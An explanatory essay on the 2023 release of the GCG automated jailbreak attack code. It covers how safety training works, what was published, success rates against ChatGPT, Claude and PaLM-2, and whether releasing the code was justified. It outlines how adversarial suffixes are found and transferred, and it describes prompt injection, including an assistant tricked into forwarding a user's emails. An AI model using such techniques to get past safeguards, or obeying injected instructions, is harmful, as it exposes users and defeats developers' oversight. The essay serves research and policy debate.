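# The 2023 release of working jailbreak attack code and the case for publishing it

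## What is a jailbreak attack, and why is publishing one disputed?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take in text and predict, piece by piece, what should come next. People have written jailbreaks by hand ever since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In July 2023, six researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University or the Center for AI Safety, described a program that finds jailbreaks automatically in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They also put the code online. Judging whether they should have published it takes some background on how chatbots refuse and how attacks on them work.

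### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, which Kolter (2023), one of the paper's authors, described in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of internet text. (Kolter, an outsider to the big laboratories, guessed that it was some 10 trillion fragments.) That text contains plenty that developers don't want repeated, so in fine-tuning they train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some show it how to follow instructions, some show which answers people prefer, and some pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. From a modest number of refusals, the model learns to decline harmful requests that appeared nowhere in its training. In April 2023, for instance, ChatGPT would not explain how to pick a lock, Metz (2023)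 reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*.

Fine-tuning of this kind makes the model less likely to reveal whatever it learned about locks in pretraining when someone asks, but it does not delete that knowledge. Kolter says developers have "plastered over" it.

Safety training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares models with and without safety training, word by word, on harmful requests, and finds much of the difference in the opening words of the reply. Even a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal when given its first words, because in ordinary writing people who apologise for refusing seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore appear to work while teaching a model little more than to open with an apology. Developers have since tried other methods.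 Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three of them on three small models. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, that did not reduce the model's general ability, and that a developer could correct with small edits. No method achieved all three, and they warn against treating any of them as a reliable defence.

Developers can't solve the problem simply by training models to refuse more, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Testers therefore treat refusal as a balance. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) counts both how reliably a model declines harmful requests and whether it still answers harmless ones. *Jailbroken* (2023) traces the failures of safety training to two causes. First, developers train the same model to be helpful and to be safe, and an input can set those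 aims against each other. Second, pretraining covers nearly everything people write, while safety training covers far less, so a model can understand kinds of requests that it was never trained to refuse.

### Jailbreaks written by hand

The word "jailbreak" comes from the iPhone, whose owners "jailbroke" it to install apps that Apple had not approved. Early chatbot jailbreaks were passages of ordinary prose, and some people wrote them as a hobby. Metz profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who ran a website where visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked.

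For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 user accounts. Most of those accounts posted a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers then tried the jailbreaks on six models and recorded the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. Five jailbreaks reached 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

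Companies do respond to jailbreaks. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had told Metz to expect "sort of a race", in which people found new jailbreaks as old ones stopped working.

Jailbreaks still work, though defences have improved. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that a skilled attacker given ten attempts would get past a model's safeguards about half the time. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its testers did not break two of four leading models, but broke each of the other two for under $300. On tests that seek help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a single jailbreak attempt a 1.4%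 chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, though an attacker may try more than once.

### Adversarial examples, open weights and transfer

Writing a jailbreak by hand takes patience and some feel for how a chatbot responds. The idea of having a computer search for one came from research on image recognition a decade before the 2023 paper. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, yet make a network that had labelled it correctly label it an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Changes found by deliberate search fooled networks far more effectively than random noise did. When the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still identified about half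 correctly. It identified none of the digits altered by deliberate search, even though those were far more legible.

The search works because a network is a long calculation, and anyone who can see the numbers inside it can work out which way to nudge each pixel to make the answer worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why invisible nudges are enough. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If it has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by a tiny amount *ε* in the unhelpful direction shifts the total by *ε* × *m* × *n*. A colour photograph can easily have a hundred thousand input values, so negligible nudges can add up to a significant shift.

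This method is harder to apply to text. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as one can darken a pixel, and has to replace one whole word fragment with another. According to Zou and colleagues, this is largely why earlier attempts at automatic jailbreaking had done poorly.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers inside it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls all other models closed. With ChatGPT, which is closed, users send text over the internet and get text back, while OpenAI keeps the weights and can watch for misuse or cut a user off. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, and it cannot recall copies of the weights once people have downloaded them.

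Attacks that need a model's weights can also threaten closed models, because an attack built on one model tends to work on another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed it when they built adversarial digits against each of six small networks and fed them to the other five, which got between 2% and 87% of them wrong, depending on the pair. Transfer is uneven but still useful to an attacker. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes preparing the attack on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then trying it on one they don't. Matt Fredrikson, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that people can attack a huge closed chatbot model by studying small ones that are free to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*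 (2026) estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so attackers have plenty of recent substitutes.

In 2023, nobody knew why a jailbreak developed on one model can also work on other models. Kolter thought the most likely reason was that the models are all trained on much the same text, but he called this a hypothesis.

### Dual use and marginal risk

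Goodfellow and colleagues published their fast way of fooling networks and wrote, "We regard the knowledge of this flaw as an opportunity to fix it." They had some evidence for this view. When they used the attack program to generate adversarial digits in bulk and trained a network on them, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Jailbreak attack code is dual use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Many computer security tools are too. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of tools that find software flaws automatically, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Criminals use them to find a way in, while software makers use them to find and fix the same flaws first. An attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to fix them all, but defenders usually have better access to their own systems.

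Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. This is a more useful idea than "dual use", a label that also fits kitchen knives. In his talk, Kolter showed a jailbroken ChatGPT explaining how to hot-wire a car, and immediately acknowledged that he could look this up on the internet. If so, the marginal risk of that answer is close to zero, however harmful car theft may be.

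Researchers can sometimes measure marginal risk by experiment, comparing what one group can do using only the internet with what another can do using a chatbot. The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites early studies of this sort, in which people with 2023 chatbots found information related to bioweapons at about the same rate as people without them.

Such studies are rare, and arguments about risk often skip the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues, who were writing about the release of open-weight models, propose that an analyst should:

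1. name the threat and who would carry it out;
2. establish how much of that harm happens already;
3. establish what defences exist already;
4. show what the release adds to the harm;
5. ask how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. When they applied the list themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models had made it easy for non-experts to produce such forgeries, which used to be laborious. The same reasoning applies to attack code, where the baseline is the jailbreaks already in circulation.

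Low marginal risk is not by itself a reason to publish, and Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that if each release is judged only against the one before it, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no one approved.

### Four things a researcher can publish

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean several different acts. Suppose, by analogy, that a locksmith discovers a popular padlock will open without its key. She could publish any of the following:

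1. The finding that a flaw exists. Owners now know to worry. A burglar knows that the flaw is worth looking for, but he still has to find it, and that takes a locksmith's skill.
2. The method in words. She explains which part of the mechanism gives way and why. A reader with training and a workshop can now build a tool. For a jailbreak, the reader would need to know machine learning and be able to program.
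3. Code that runs. This is like giving away a machine that cuts keys to fit the padlock. Its user has to be able to operate the machine but need not understand the lock.
4. Finished attack strings, meaning text that already works as a jailbreak. These are the cut keys. Anyone who can copy and paste can use one.

The skill needed for misuse drops at each step, and the industry now considers this when it rates jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a scale based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

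If a developer changes a model's safeguards, existing jailbreak strings stop working, but the attack code may well generate new ones. The code can therefore remain useful longer than any string it produces. Existing strings fail only if the developer makes such a change, however. When FAR.AI examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a jailbreak published for the previous version still worked without alteration.

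Each reduction in the skill an attack requires also helps honest readers, which is why publication is disputed. A company that reads only that a flaw exists cannot check whether its own chatbot has it. With a written description of the method, it can do so after some work. With running code, it can test its current model right away, train against the results, and check whether a promised fix works. Academics without a large laboratory gain even more. But researchers cannot publish to these readers without also reaching misusers. Shen and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale. They acknowledged that their study could invite misuse, judged that awareness mattered more, and notified the companies concerned. Computer security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish everything at once or warn the maker first, and the field has norms for both. For attack code against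 chatbots, people who favour release have to show that defenders gain more from it than misusers do, and that a written description would not have given defenders most of the same benefit.

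## What was published in July 2023, and who was warned?

On Thursday 27 July 2023, Zou and colleagues released material at all four levels: the finding, the method in words, working code and a few finished attack strings. Earlier that week they had warned the companies whose chatbots they had jailbroken.

### What came out, and when

| Item | Date | Level of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 27 July 2023 | Finding and method, with some finished strings in an appendix |
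| Code | 27 July 2023 | Running code |
| AdvBench, a set of test requests | July 2023, with the code | None: it contains no attack |
| Website | July 2023 | Finding, with a few finished strings |
| Demonstration notebook | 16 August 2023 | Running code, in an easier form |

The July paper had four authors. Andy Zou was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where Kolter and Fredrikson were associate professors. Zifan Wang, a former student there, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, researchers at Google DeepMind, discussed the project with the team and commented on several drafts. The team thanked them in July and added them as authors in the revised version of 20 December 2023.

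The paper explains the method in prose and two short algorithms, and its abstract links to the code. The team created the code's online repository just after midnight UTC on 27 July, about 17 hours before submitting the paper, according to the entry *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A repository can be private at first, so the public may have got the code later that day. The team released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell a program as long as they keep the copyright notice with it.

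Besides the search program, the repository had ready-made scripts for rerunning the paper's experiments, including the search across several models that produced the strings for use against ChatGPT and other closed chatbots. A tool that attacked one open-weight model at a time would have been enough for other researchers to confirm that the method worked. By including the multi-model search, the team also let them check the more alarming claim about closed chatbots, and gave misusers the part they would want most.

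The attack code was for specialists. The team ran its experiments on Nvidia A100s, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The code supported only two families of open-weight models and, according to its instructions, would probably go wrong with any other without showing an error.

The notebook of August lowered that bar. A notebook is a document that mixes explanation with code the reader can run piece by piece, and people could open this one in Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. It held a stripped-down version of the attack, aimed at Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, and the team recommended it only for getting to know the method. By then the researchers had seen almost three weeks of reaction to the release, and they still chose to make the attack easier to try. (A year later came nanoGCG, a faster version that was easier still.)

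AdvBench, which falls outside the four-level scale, consists of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful statements, such as threats, that a model should never write. The team wrote 50 requests and 100 statements by hand, then showed samples of them to an "uncensored" open-weight model, one without the usual refusals, and had it generate more. The requests come without answers, so they are of little use to someone who wants to misuse a model, but they let researchers compare attack success rates by testing on the same requests.

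The website shows GPT-3.5's recorded replies to a few requests with and without a suffix. Visitors can't enter their own requests. Zou and colleagues write that they picked examples vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm.

### How the attack works, in outline

The team named its method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The user supplies a harmful request, and the program searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of characters to add to the end of the request. GCG needs a lot of computing power, and it needs an open-weight model because it uses the model's internal values.

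The program searches only for a way to make the model likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. It doesn't target the harmful content itself, such as instructions for a bomb, so its user doesn't need to know what that content would be. Kolter explained in his talk that a model that begins this way will usually go on to answer the request. That fits the later finding that much of what safety training changes is in the first few words of a reply.

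The program improves its string over repeated rounds. In each, it uses the model's internal values to estimate which single replacements might help, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Testing is necessary because the estimates are rough, since the internal values describe the effect of a change smaller than any possible in text. Kolter called GCG about the simplest method one could build on this kind of information, and said his team's more elaborate ideas had so far done no better.

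A string found for one request on one model might work nowhere else, so the researchers had the program search for a single suffix that worked on many requests at once, and in some runs on several models at once. They then tested the result on 100 requests not used in the search. One suffix got Vicuna, a small open-weight chatbot, to comply with 98% of them, and another got a small version of Llama 2 to comply with 84%.

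The search mostly produces a jumble of words, punctuation and scraps of computer code, though parts of it sometimes make sense. Zou and colleagues found one string containing what reads like a clumsy instruction to agree, and Kolter said the search often arrived at a phrase that people already used in jailbreaks they wrote by hand. He told Cade Metz (2023), who covered the release for The New York Times (and is not the Metz who profiled Alex Albert), that people could create "as many of these attacks as you want".

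### How well the strings worked on closed chatbots

According to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers had already broken Meta's open-weight model and were discussing the result when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. They had not set out to attack closed chatbots, and were surprised that the attack worked.

They then tested this with 388 harmful requests on five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM-2. ("Claude 1" here means Claude Instant, a lighter model than the full Claude.) They found the strings by searching only on open-weight models, then pasted them after each request. The attack success rates below are for models several generations behind today's.

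| Model | Request alone | Best of three short strings | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column has the best-known kind of figure. The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 is the share of requests on which at least one of four strings worked. Three were short, and the fourth joined those three end to end. The researchers tried them one after another on each request, which is a fair model of a patient attacker who has all four strings, but not of someone who has found one on a website. The joined string alone worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5. On GPT-4 it worked on only 24.2%, less than the best short string, because GPT-4 often failed to interpret such a long jumble and replied with a request for clarification.

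PaLM-2 had more chances to fail than the other models. Its answers varied between attempts, so the researchers checked eight answers for each string and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. With four strings, that made up to 32 answers per request.

The paper's text gives somewhat higher numbers for OpenAI's models than the table does: 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The difference is trivial for GPT-3.5, but it moves GPT-4 from slightly less than half to slightly more than half. The higher figures also appeared four days after the release in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. The table's figures are better to use because the researchers describe how they arrived at them.

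These tests also set a fairly low bar for "success", which required only that the model make a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, whether or not the answer was any good. Models differ in how well they can explain how to make an explosive, and the researchers wanted to measure willingness separately from skill. The rates therefore measure how often the refusals failed, but not how often a misuser would have got something that worked. When Kolter's audience watched ChatGPT explain how to hot-wire a car, he told them he had no idea whether the instructions were right.

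GPT-3.5 was much more vulnerable to the attacks than Claude 2. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the results suggest newer models are safer, but they suspected another cause. Vicuna's makers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and research on images had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. If they were right, an attacker with a rough copy of Claude 2 might have done much better against Claude 2. The researchers proposed making such copies to test this. They also noticed that Claude's website seemed to screen messages before they reached the model, which may have lowered the success rate.

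Some of the successes needed human help. The paper has a screenshot of Claude 2 complying with a harmful request, but the researchers first had to prime it with a conversation they had designed. In another trial, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded. Half a minute of extra work hardly matters to an attacker, but the human help does matter for judging how much the automatic method achieved by itself, which was very little against Claude 2.

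Claude 2, a leading chatbot, withstood all four strings on about 98% of requests, but public accounts of the release tended to leave this out. Metz wrote that the researchers had shown how anyone could use any of the leading chatbots to produce nearly unlimited harmful information. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* described suffixes that make any model's safety controls fail.

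### What the researchers held back

Zou and colleagues wrote in the paper and on the website that they thought it right to "disclose this research in full", and the website specifies that this includes the method, the code and the web page itself. But they also write in the paper that they avoid quoting whole attack strings to limit harm, and they print only fragments in the discussion. They cut the detailed dangerous passages from the chatbots' answers. Metz reported that they revealed some of their suffixes and withheld others to prevent widespread misuse.

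The paper does not fully follow its own rule. Its appendix includes screenshots of chatbots answering a harmful request, and the whole string is legible in those for ChatGPT, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and Llama 2. The Times also printed a suffix.

Those screenshots showed a request for a plan to destroy humanity, and the answers were grand, vague and useless. That made it a sensible example if the worry was what the chatbot might say. It did less to reduce the risk from the string, because these strings were built to work on many different requests. A reader could replace the fanciful request with a practical one.

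"In full" is therefore accurate for the method and the code, but not for the finished strings. Kolter was more exact in December 2023, when he said that they had released the code, the data and "some attacks". Withholding the other strings would have done little to stop a determined attacker, since anyone able to run the code could make replacements. It makes more sense as a way to limit casual misuse by people who could not run the code, and it also left the companies fewer strings to block. But the team had published several strings, and one that works is enough for casual misuse.

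### The warning to the companies

Zou and colleagues say they told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and the Center for AI Safety lists the same four companies. Metz mentions only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and says they were told earlier in the week of publication. The paper came out on a Thursday, so a warning on the Monday would have given the companies three days. Kolter said the team disclosed "a little bit beforehand".

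It is less clear what the companies received. Zou and colleagues write that they disclosed the results of the study, while Metz refers to the methods, and neither mentions the code. The difference matters because a company that had only the results could do little more than block the strings it saw.

Google may have learned of the attack early, because Carlini and Nasr, two researchers at Google DeepMind, had read drafts of the paper. But their knowing about it was not the same as formal notice to the people who ran Bard, and nothing in the paper's acknowledgments indicates that they passed it on.

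The warning could help Meta improve the next version of Llama, but not the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. The same limit applied to the makers of other open-weight models on which the strings worked, such as Falcon and Pythia, who are not on the list of four.

Three of the companies replied through the Times. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that it was looking into ways to thwart such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard already had important guardrails, "like the ones posited by this research", and that Google would keep improving them. Metz quotes no reply from Meta about the attack. In these statements, no one promises a fix. No one complains about the publication or the short notice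 either, though a company has obvious reasons to avoid a public quarrel with academics who have just broken its product.

The researchers told Metz that companies could block the suffixes they had found, but that nobody knew how to stop all attacks of this kind. Fredrikson said the same in Carnegie Mellon's announcement. A few days is enough time to block a known string, but not to retrain a large model and check that it still works properly. In 2023 it was also doubtful whether retraining would have solved the problem.

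### What the companies changed

Soon after the release, the Center for AI Safety reported that the companies had taken "preliminary measures" against the attacks, without giving details. But in December, Kolter said he did not think anyone had stopped the attacks, beyond adding a filter for the exact string that had appeared in an article about the research. He guessed that the companies had added the filter only because so many people were pasting that string in.

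Other remarks in the same talk suggest that more had happened. Claude 1 had become much harder to attack since the summer, and Kolter believed that Anthropic had applied whatever protected Claude 2 to Claude 1 as well. His team could still break Claude 1 with a little manual work.

Kolter said that his team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT about two months before the talk. The chatbot would begin to answer, then break off and decline. He inferred, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a second model to check the replies and later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use to stop a very small number of bad requests. He had some sympathy with such a decision. He doubted that these defences were worthwhile in a chatbot, but thought they would be in larger systems that act on text from strangers.

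By December, whatever OpenAI had tried was no longer stopping the attack. Kolter began his talk by jailbreaking GPT-3.5 in front of the audience. He had warned them that the attack worked only about half the time, but it worked on the first try. His string began with the same words as the ChatGPT string in the appendix of the July paper, which had been public for more than four months. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT the month before, disabling most of the handwritten jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested. In July, Zou and colleagues had thought the examples in the paper would probably stop working, because they had warned the companies.

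## How did the authors defend the release?

Zou and colleagues defended the release in nine sentences near the end of the paper and put a slightly longer version on the website. Several of them have since added to the defense in talks and interviews.

### The argument in six premises

The authors admit that their material could help people generate harmful content, but say they think it is important to publish it in full. Their argument has six premises.

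| Premise | Bears on | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The techniques are simple to implement. | Harm | Programmers with only the paper to go on got the attack working quickly |
| 2. Similar techniques had already appeared in print. | Harm | Earlier published methods broke the same chatbots |
| 3. Any dedicated team intent on misuse would discover them in the end. | Harm | Other groups reached the method independently, and soon |
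| 4. Handwritten jailbreaks are already widespread, so the release adds little direct harm "for the time being". | Harm | Misusers could get much the same from handwritten jailbreaks as from the new ones |
| 5. The risk will grow as more people use language models and as models start to act autonomously. | Harm and benefit | People are giving models more access and more power to act |
| 6. Publishing now warns people before the stakes rise. | Benefit | Developers or their customers changed their plans because of the release |

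The last premise is partly inferred. Zou and colleagues write only that they "hope" the research will make the dangers clear. The order of their sentences implies that the warning should come early, and Wang later said so explicitly. The paper also mentions that they warned the companies, which is relevant to the harm from the printed strings but not from the code.

Four of the six premises concern only harm, and all four could be true of a release that helped nobody. The argument for a benefit rests on the hope that people will heed a warning and the hope, stated in the last sentence, that the work will "spur future research".

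The premises about harm cover different kinds of people who might misuse a model. A dedicated team would find the method without help, and someone with no technical skill could already copy a handwritten jailbreak from a website. Attack code most helps the people in between, who can run the program but could never have invented it. A defender of the release has to argue that handwritten jailbreaks would have been enough for this group too.

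On the website, though, Zou and colleagues stress how much better their attack is than handwritten jailbreaks, which take a lot of effort to write and are often easy for companies to patch. Their program can keep producing new ones. This made the discovery important, but it is also a reason to doubt that releasing the program added little to the jailbreaks already in circulation.

Both claims can be true if the harm depends on what a jailbroken chatbot will tell people rather than on the number of ways to jailbreak it. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot and already has one working jailbreak gains little from a thousand more. The claim of small harm therefore needs evidence that such a person could nearly always find a working handwritten jailbreak. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence of this for 2023, when they found a highly effective jailbreak that had been online for months.

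The claim that the techniques are simple gives the defence only limited support. Zou and colleagues also write that their work "significantly advances the state-of-the-art", and they ask why earlier attempts had done worse if the method is straightforward. They guess that researchers had been working on easier problems, such as fooling programs that sort text into categories, where gibberish would prove little. But a method can be hard to think of and still be easy to implement once described. If this one was, its simplicity is a reason to expect more misuse after the paper came out, and it supports the release only insofar as it means the code added little to the paper.

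### "For the time being"

When Zou and colleagues claimed that the harm would be small, they were writing about the chatbots of mid-2023, which mostly answered questions, and they immediately added that they expected the risk to grow. Anyone reusing their argument to justify releasing attack code against a later model would have to show that working jailbreaks for that model are already easy to find and that the model could do little damage once jailbroken.

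Neither assumption is safe now. In 2026 FAR.AI's testers failed to break some leading models. In April of that year Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos only to security researchers. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought this restriction was necessary. If a model is too risky for general release even with its safeguards in place, a tool for removing those safeguards can hardly add only a little risk.

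The claim of low harm applied only to 2023, but the code can still be used later. To address later harm, the argument relies on the premise that a dedicated team would have found the method anyway. If so, the release only gave misusers the method sooner, and the harm it caused is the extra misuse between July 2023 and the date when someone else would have found it.

The harm was small if that gap was short, because jailbroken chatbots could do little damage at the time, but a long gap would have extended into the period that Zou and colleagues themselves expected to be more dangerous. They write that a dedicated team would "ultimately" succeed, which does not indicate how long the gap might be.

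They don't estimate how long "the time being" would last either, although a forecast was available. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the attack also covered a US Senate hearing at which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified. He warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems could supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. On that forecast, the period of small harm might have ended by 2026.

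The same newsletter opens with the claims that language models can give step-by-step instructions for creating a pandemic pathogen and that safety controls are "almost useless" against the new attack. It is hard to believe both claims and also call the added harm small. A defender would have to reply that handwritten jailbreaks could already get the same instructions, or that the instructions were no real help. The early studies of 2023 chatbots and bioweapons information partly support the second reply.

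### What the authors said later

In the lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues make the plainest case for the release. They call releasing the paper, the code and some example strings "the right strategy". A chatbot that says mean things to its user does little harm "at this point", they argue, but autonomous agents that read the web and take actions could be "pretty scary". They wanted to raise awareness "before we rush full speed into this".

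"Mean things" understates what the attack could produce. A few slides earlier, Wang and colleagues list some of their test requests, including a tutorial for a homemade bomb and a virus to destroy a city's power grid. The argument works only if the chatbots of 2023 were bad at such tasks, and the team deliberately did not measure how good they were.

Kolter gave a fuller defence in December 2023, when he asked his audience whether anyone should care about these attacks. He more or less accepted the argument that attacks on chatbots matter little because chatbots only repeat or recombine what is on the internet. He was worried about larger systems in which a language model reads text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, and a model processing it for an innocent user obeys. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked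 into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* gives the example of an assistant that is asked to summarise a document but follows its hidden instructions and forwards the user's private emails. An automatically generated string can make the model more likely to obey.

Kolter had a fresh example of how quickly the attack could expose a weak defence. The previous Thursday, Meta had released Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Later that day his team ran the attack on it and found a string that made it label anything safe. (Meta, he added, had not been trying to make it withstand such attacks.)

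He thought releasing the code had been right, and that the best response was for people to be "widely aware" of the flaw and then use language models only where they had proper protection or where a failure would do little harm. He said he used ChatGPT all the time and was not telling people to give up the technology.

Kolter's talk strengthens the case for a warning but weakens the claim that the harm was small. In July the team had described the danger from systems that act on a model's output as still to come. Five months later Kolter said that language models in larger systems were already a problem, which suggests that "the time being" was short.

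On the day of the release, Fredrikson described a different benefit, saying that learning to mount an attack "is often the first step in developing a strong defense". Carnegie Mellon University explained in its announcement that many proposed defences for image-recognition systems build directly on the attacks. The ethics statement mentions this benefit only as a hope for future research. Yet it supports releasing code much better than the argument about awareness does, because a newspaper story can make people aware of a flaw, but developers can't use one to train a model to resist attacks.

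Carlini has spoken more than the other authors about why he publishes attacks. In a talk three weeks after the release, he said he worried that people would give models more control and that the harm could then be much larger. "Please don't use this to control nuclear power plants or something," he said, as Science News reported. His later remarks are more about attacks in general than about this one.

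In 2024 Carlini wrote an essay called *Why I Attack*, because people whose defences he had broken were angry with him and said he didn't care about humanity. He told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), that he attacks systems because he enjoys it and is unusually good at it. Among the systems he could attack, he looks for problems where he expects his work to do more good than harm. These reasons explain his choice of career but do little to justify any particular release.

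Carlini has given better reasons elsewhere. When he left Google DeepMind because its leadership had made publishing harder, Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that the science of security flaws in machine learning "should be open by default". He argued that the field has a lot to learn in a short time and that no single organisation can work it all out. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, but he did not list any. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that researchers have to show people how easy attacks are because those who already know won't write the papers.

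A third reason comes from Carlini's discussion of tools that claim to stop AI companies from learning an artist's style from pictures posted online. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), he described a cautious artist who would have kept her pictures offline but uploads them because she trusts such a tool. The training methods then change, and she ends up worse off than if the tool had never existed. The same reasoning applies to the 2023 release. A company may connect its chatbot to its customers' email if it thinks the chatbot's refusals are reliable, and seeing those refusals fail may make it reconsider.

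Carlini also told Machine Learning Street Talk that the field must reach a point where a random person can't easily "run some off-the-shelf GitHub code" and make a model do bad things. He had co-written a paper that came with such code, so he evidently thinks the remedy is to build models and systems that resist it rather than to withhold it.

### What the ethics statement leaves out

Zou and colleagues call the added harm small but never estimate it. Apart from the "dedicated team", they don't describe who might misuse the attack or for what. Kapoor and colleagues later proposed a list of steps for assessing marginal risk, and the first is to name the threat. A defender could answer that nobody had the data for an estimate in July 2023, and that an upper limit was enough, because no jailbreak can do much harm if the chatbot can tell people only what they could find online.

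That limit holds for instructions but not for harm that comes from volume or persuasion. Fredrikson himself told Cade Metz of The New York Times that people could use chatbots to make others believe disinformation. The team could also have taken a rough measurement by comparing a sample of the jailbroken chatbots' replies with what a search engine found for the same requests. They already had hundreds of these replies and had to judge whether each one complied.

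A bigger omission is any comparison with publishing the paper alone. Most of the premises concern the method, so they would defend the paper equally well if the team had never released any code. Only the claim that the techniques are simple to implement bears on the code itself. If that claim is true, misusers and defenders could both soon have written the program from the paper, so the code added little harm and little benefit. If it is false, the code added more of both. Anyone who argues that the code barely helped misusers but greatly helped everyone else has to point to some difference in what the two groups need.

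Misusers need only a program that works, but researchers comparing two defences need to test both with the same program, or their results mean little. A company whose chatbot survives an attack also needs to know that the defence worked, and that its engineers didn't make a mistake in rebuilding the attack. Such mistakes were a real risk, because Zou and colleagues found that a "seemingly minor" departure from an earlier method had a surprisingly large effect. This is probably the best argument for releasing the code, though the team doesn't make it. It still doesn't explain why they didn't start by giving the code only to companies and researchers who asked for it.

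The authors say only that they withheld some strings to limit harm, and they don't explain why that reason doesn't apply equally to the program that makes the strings. They had many to withhold. Kolter gave some new strings to the magazine Wired and said, "We have thousands of these," according to Fast Company.

A defender could say that withholding the strings was meant to prevent casual misuse, and that researchers lost almost nothing because they could make their own. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but the defender must then concede that if withholding the strings prevented any misuse, the handwritten jailbreaks already online were not a complete substitute for them.

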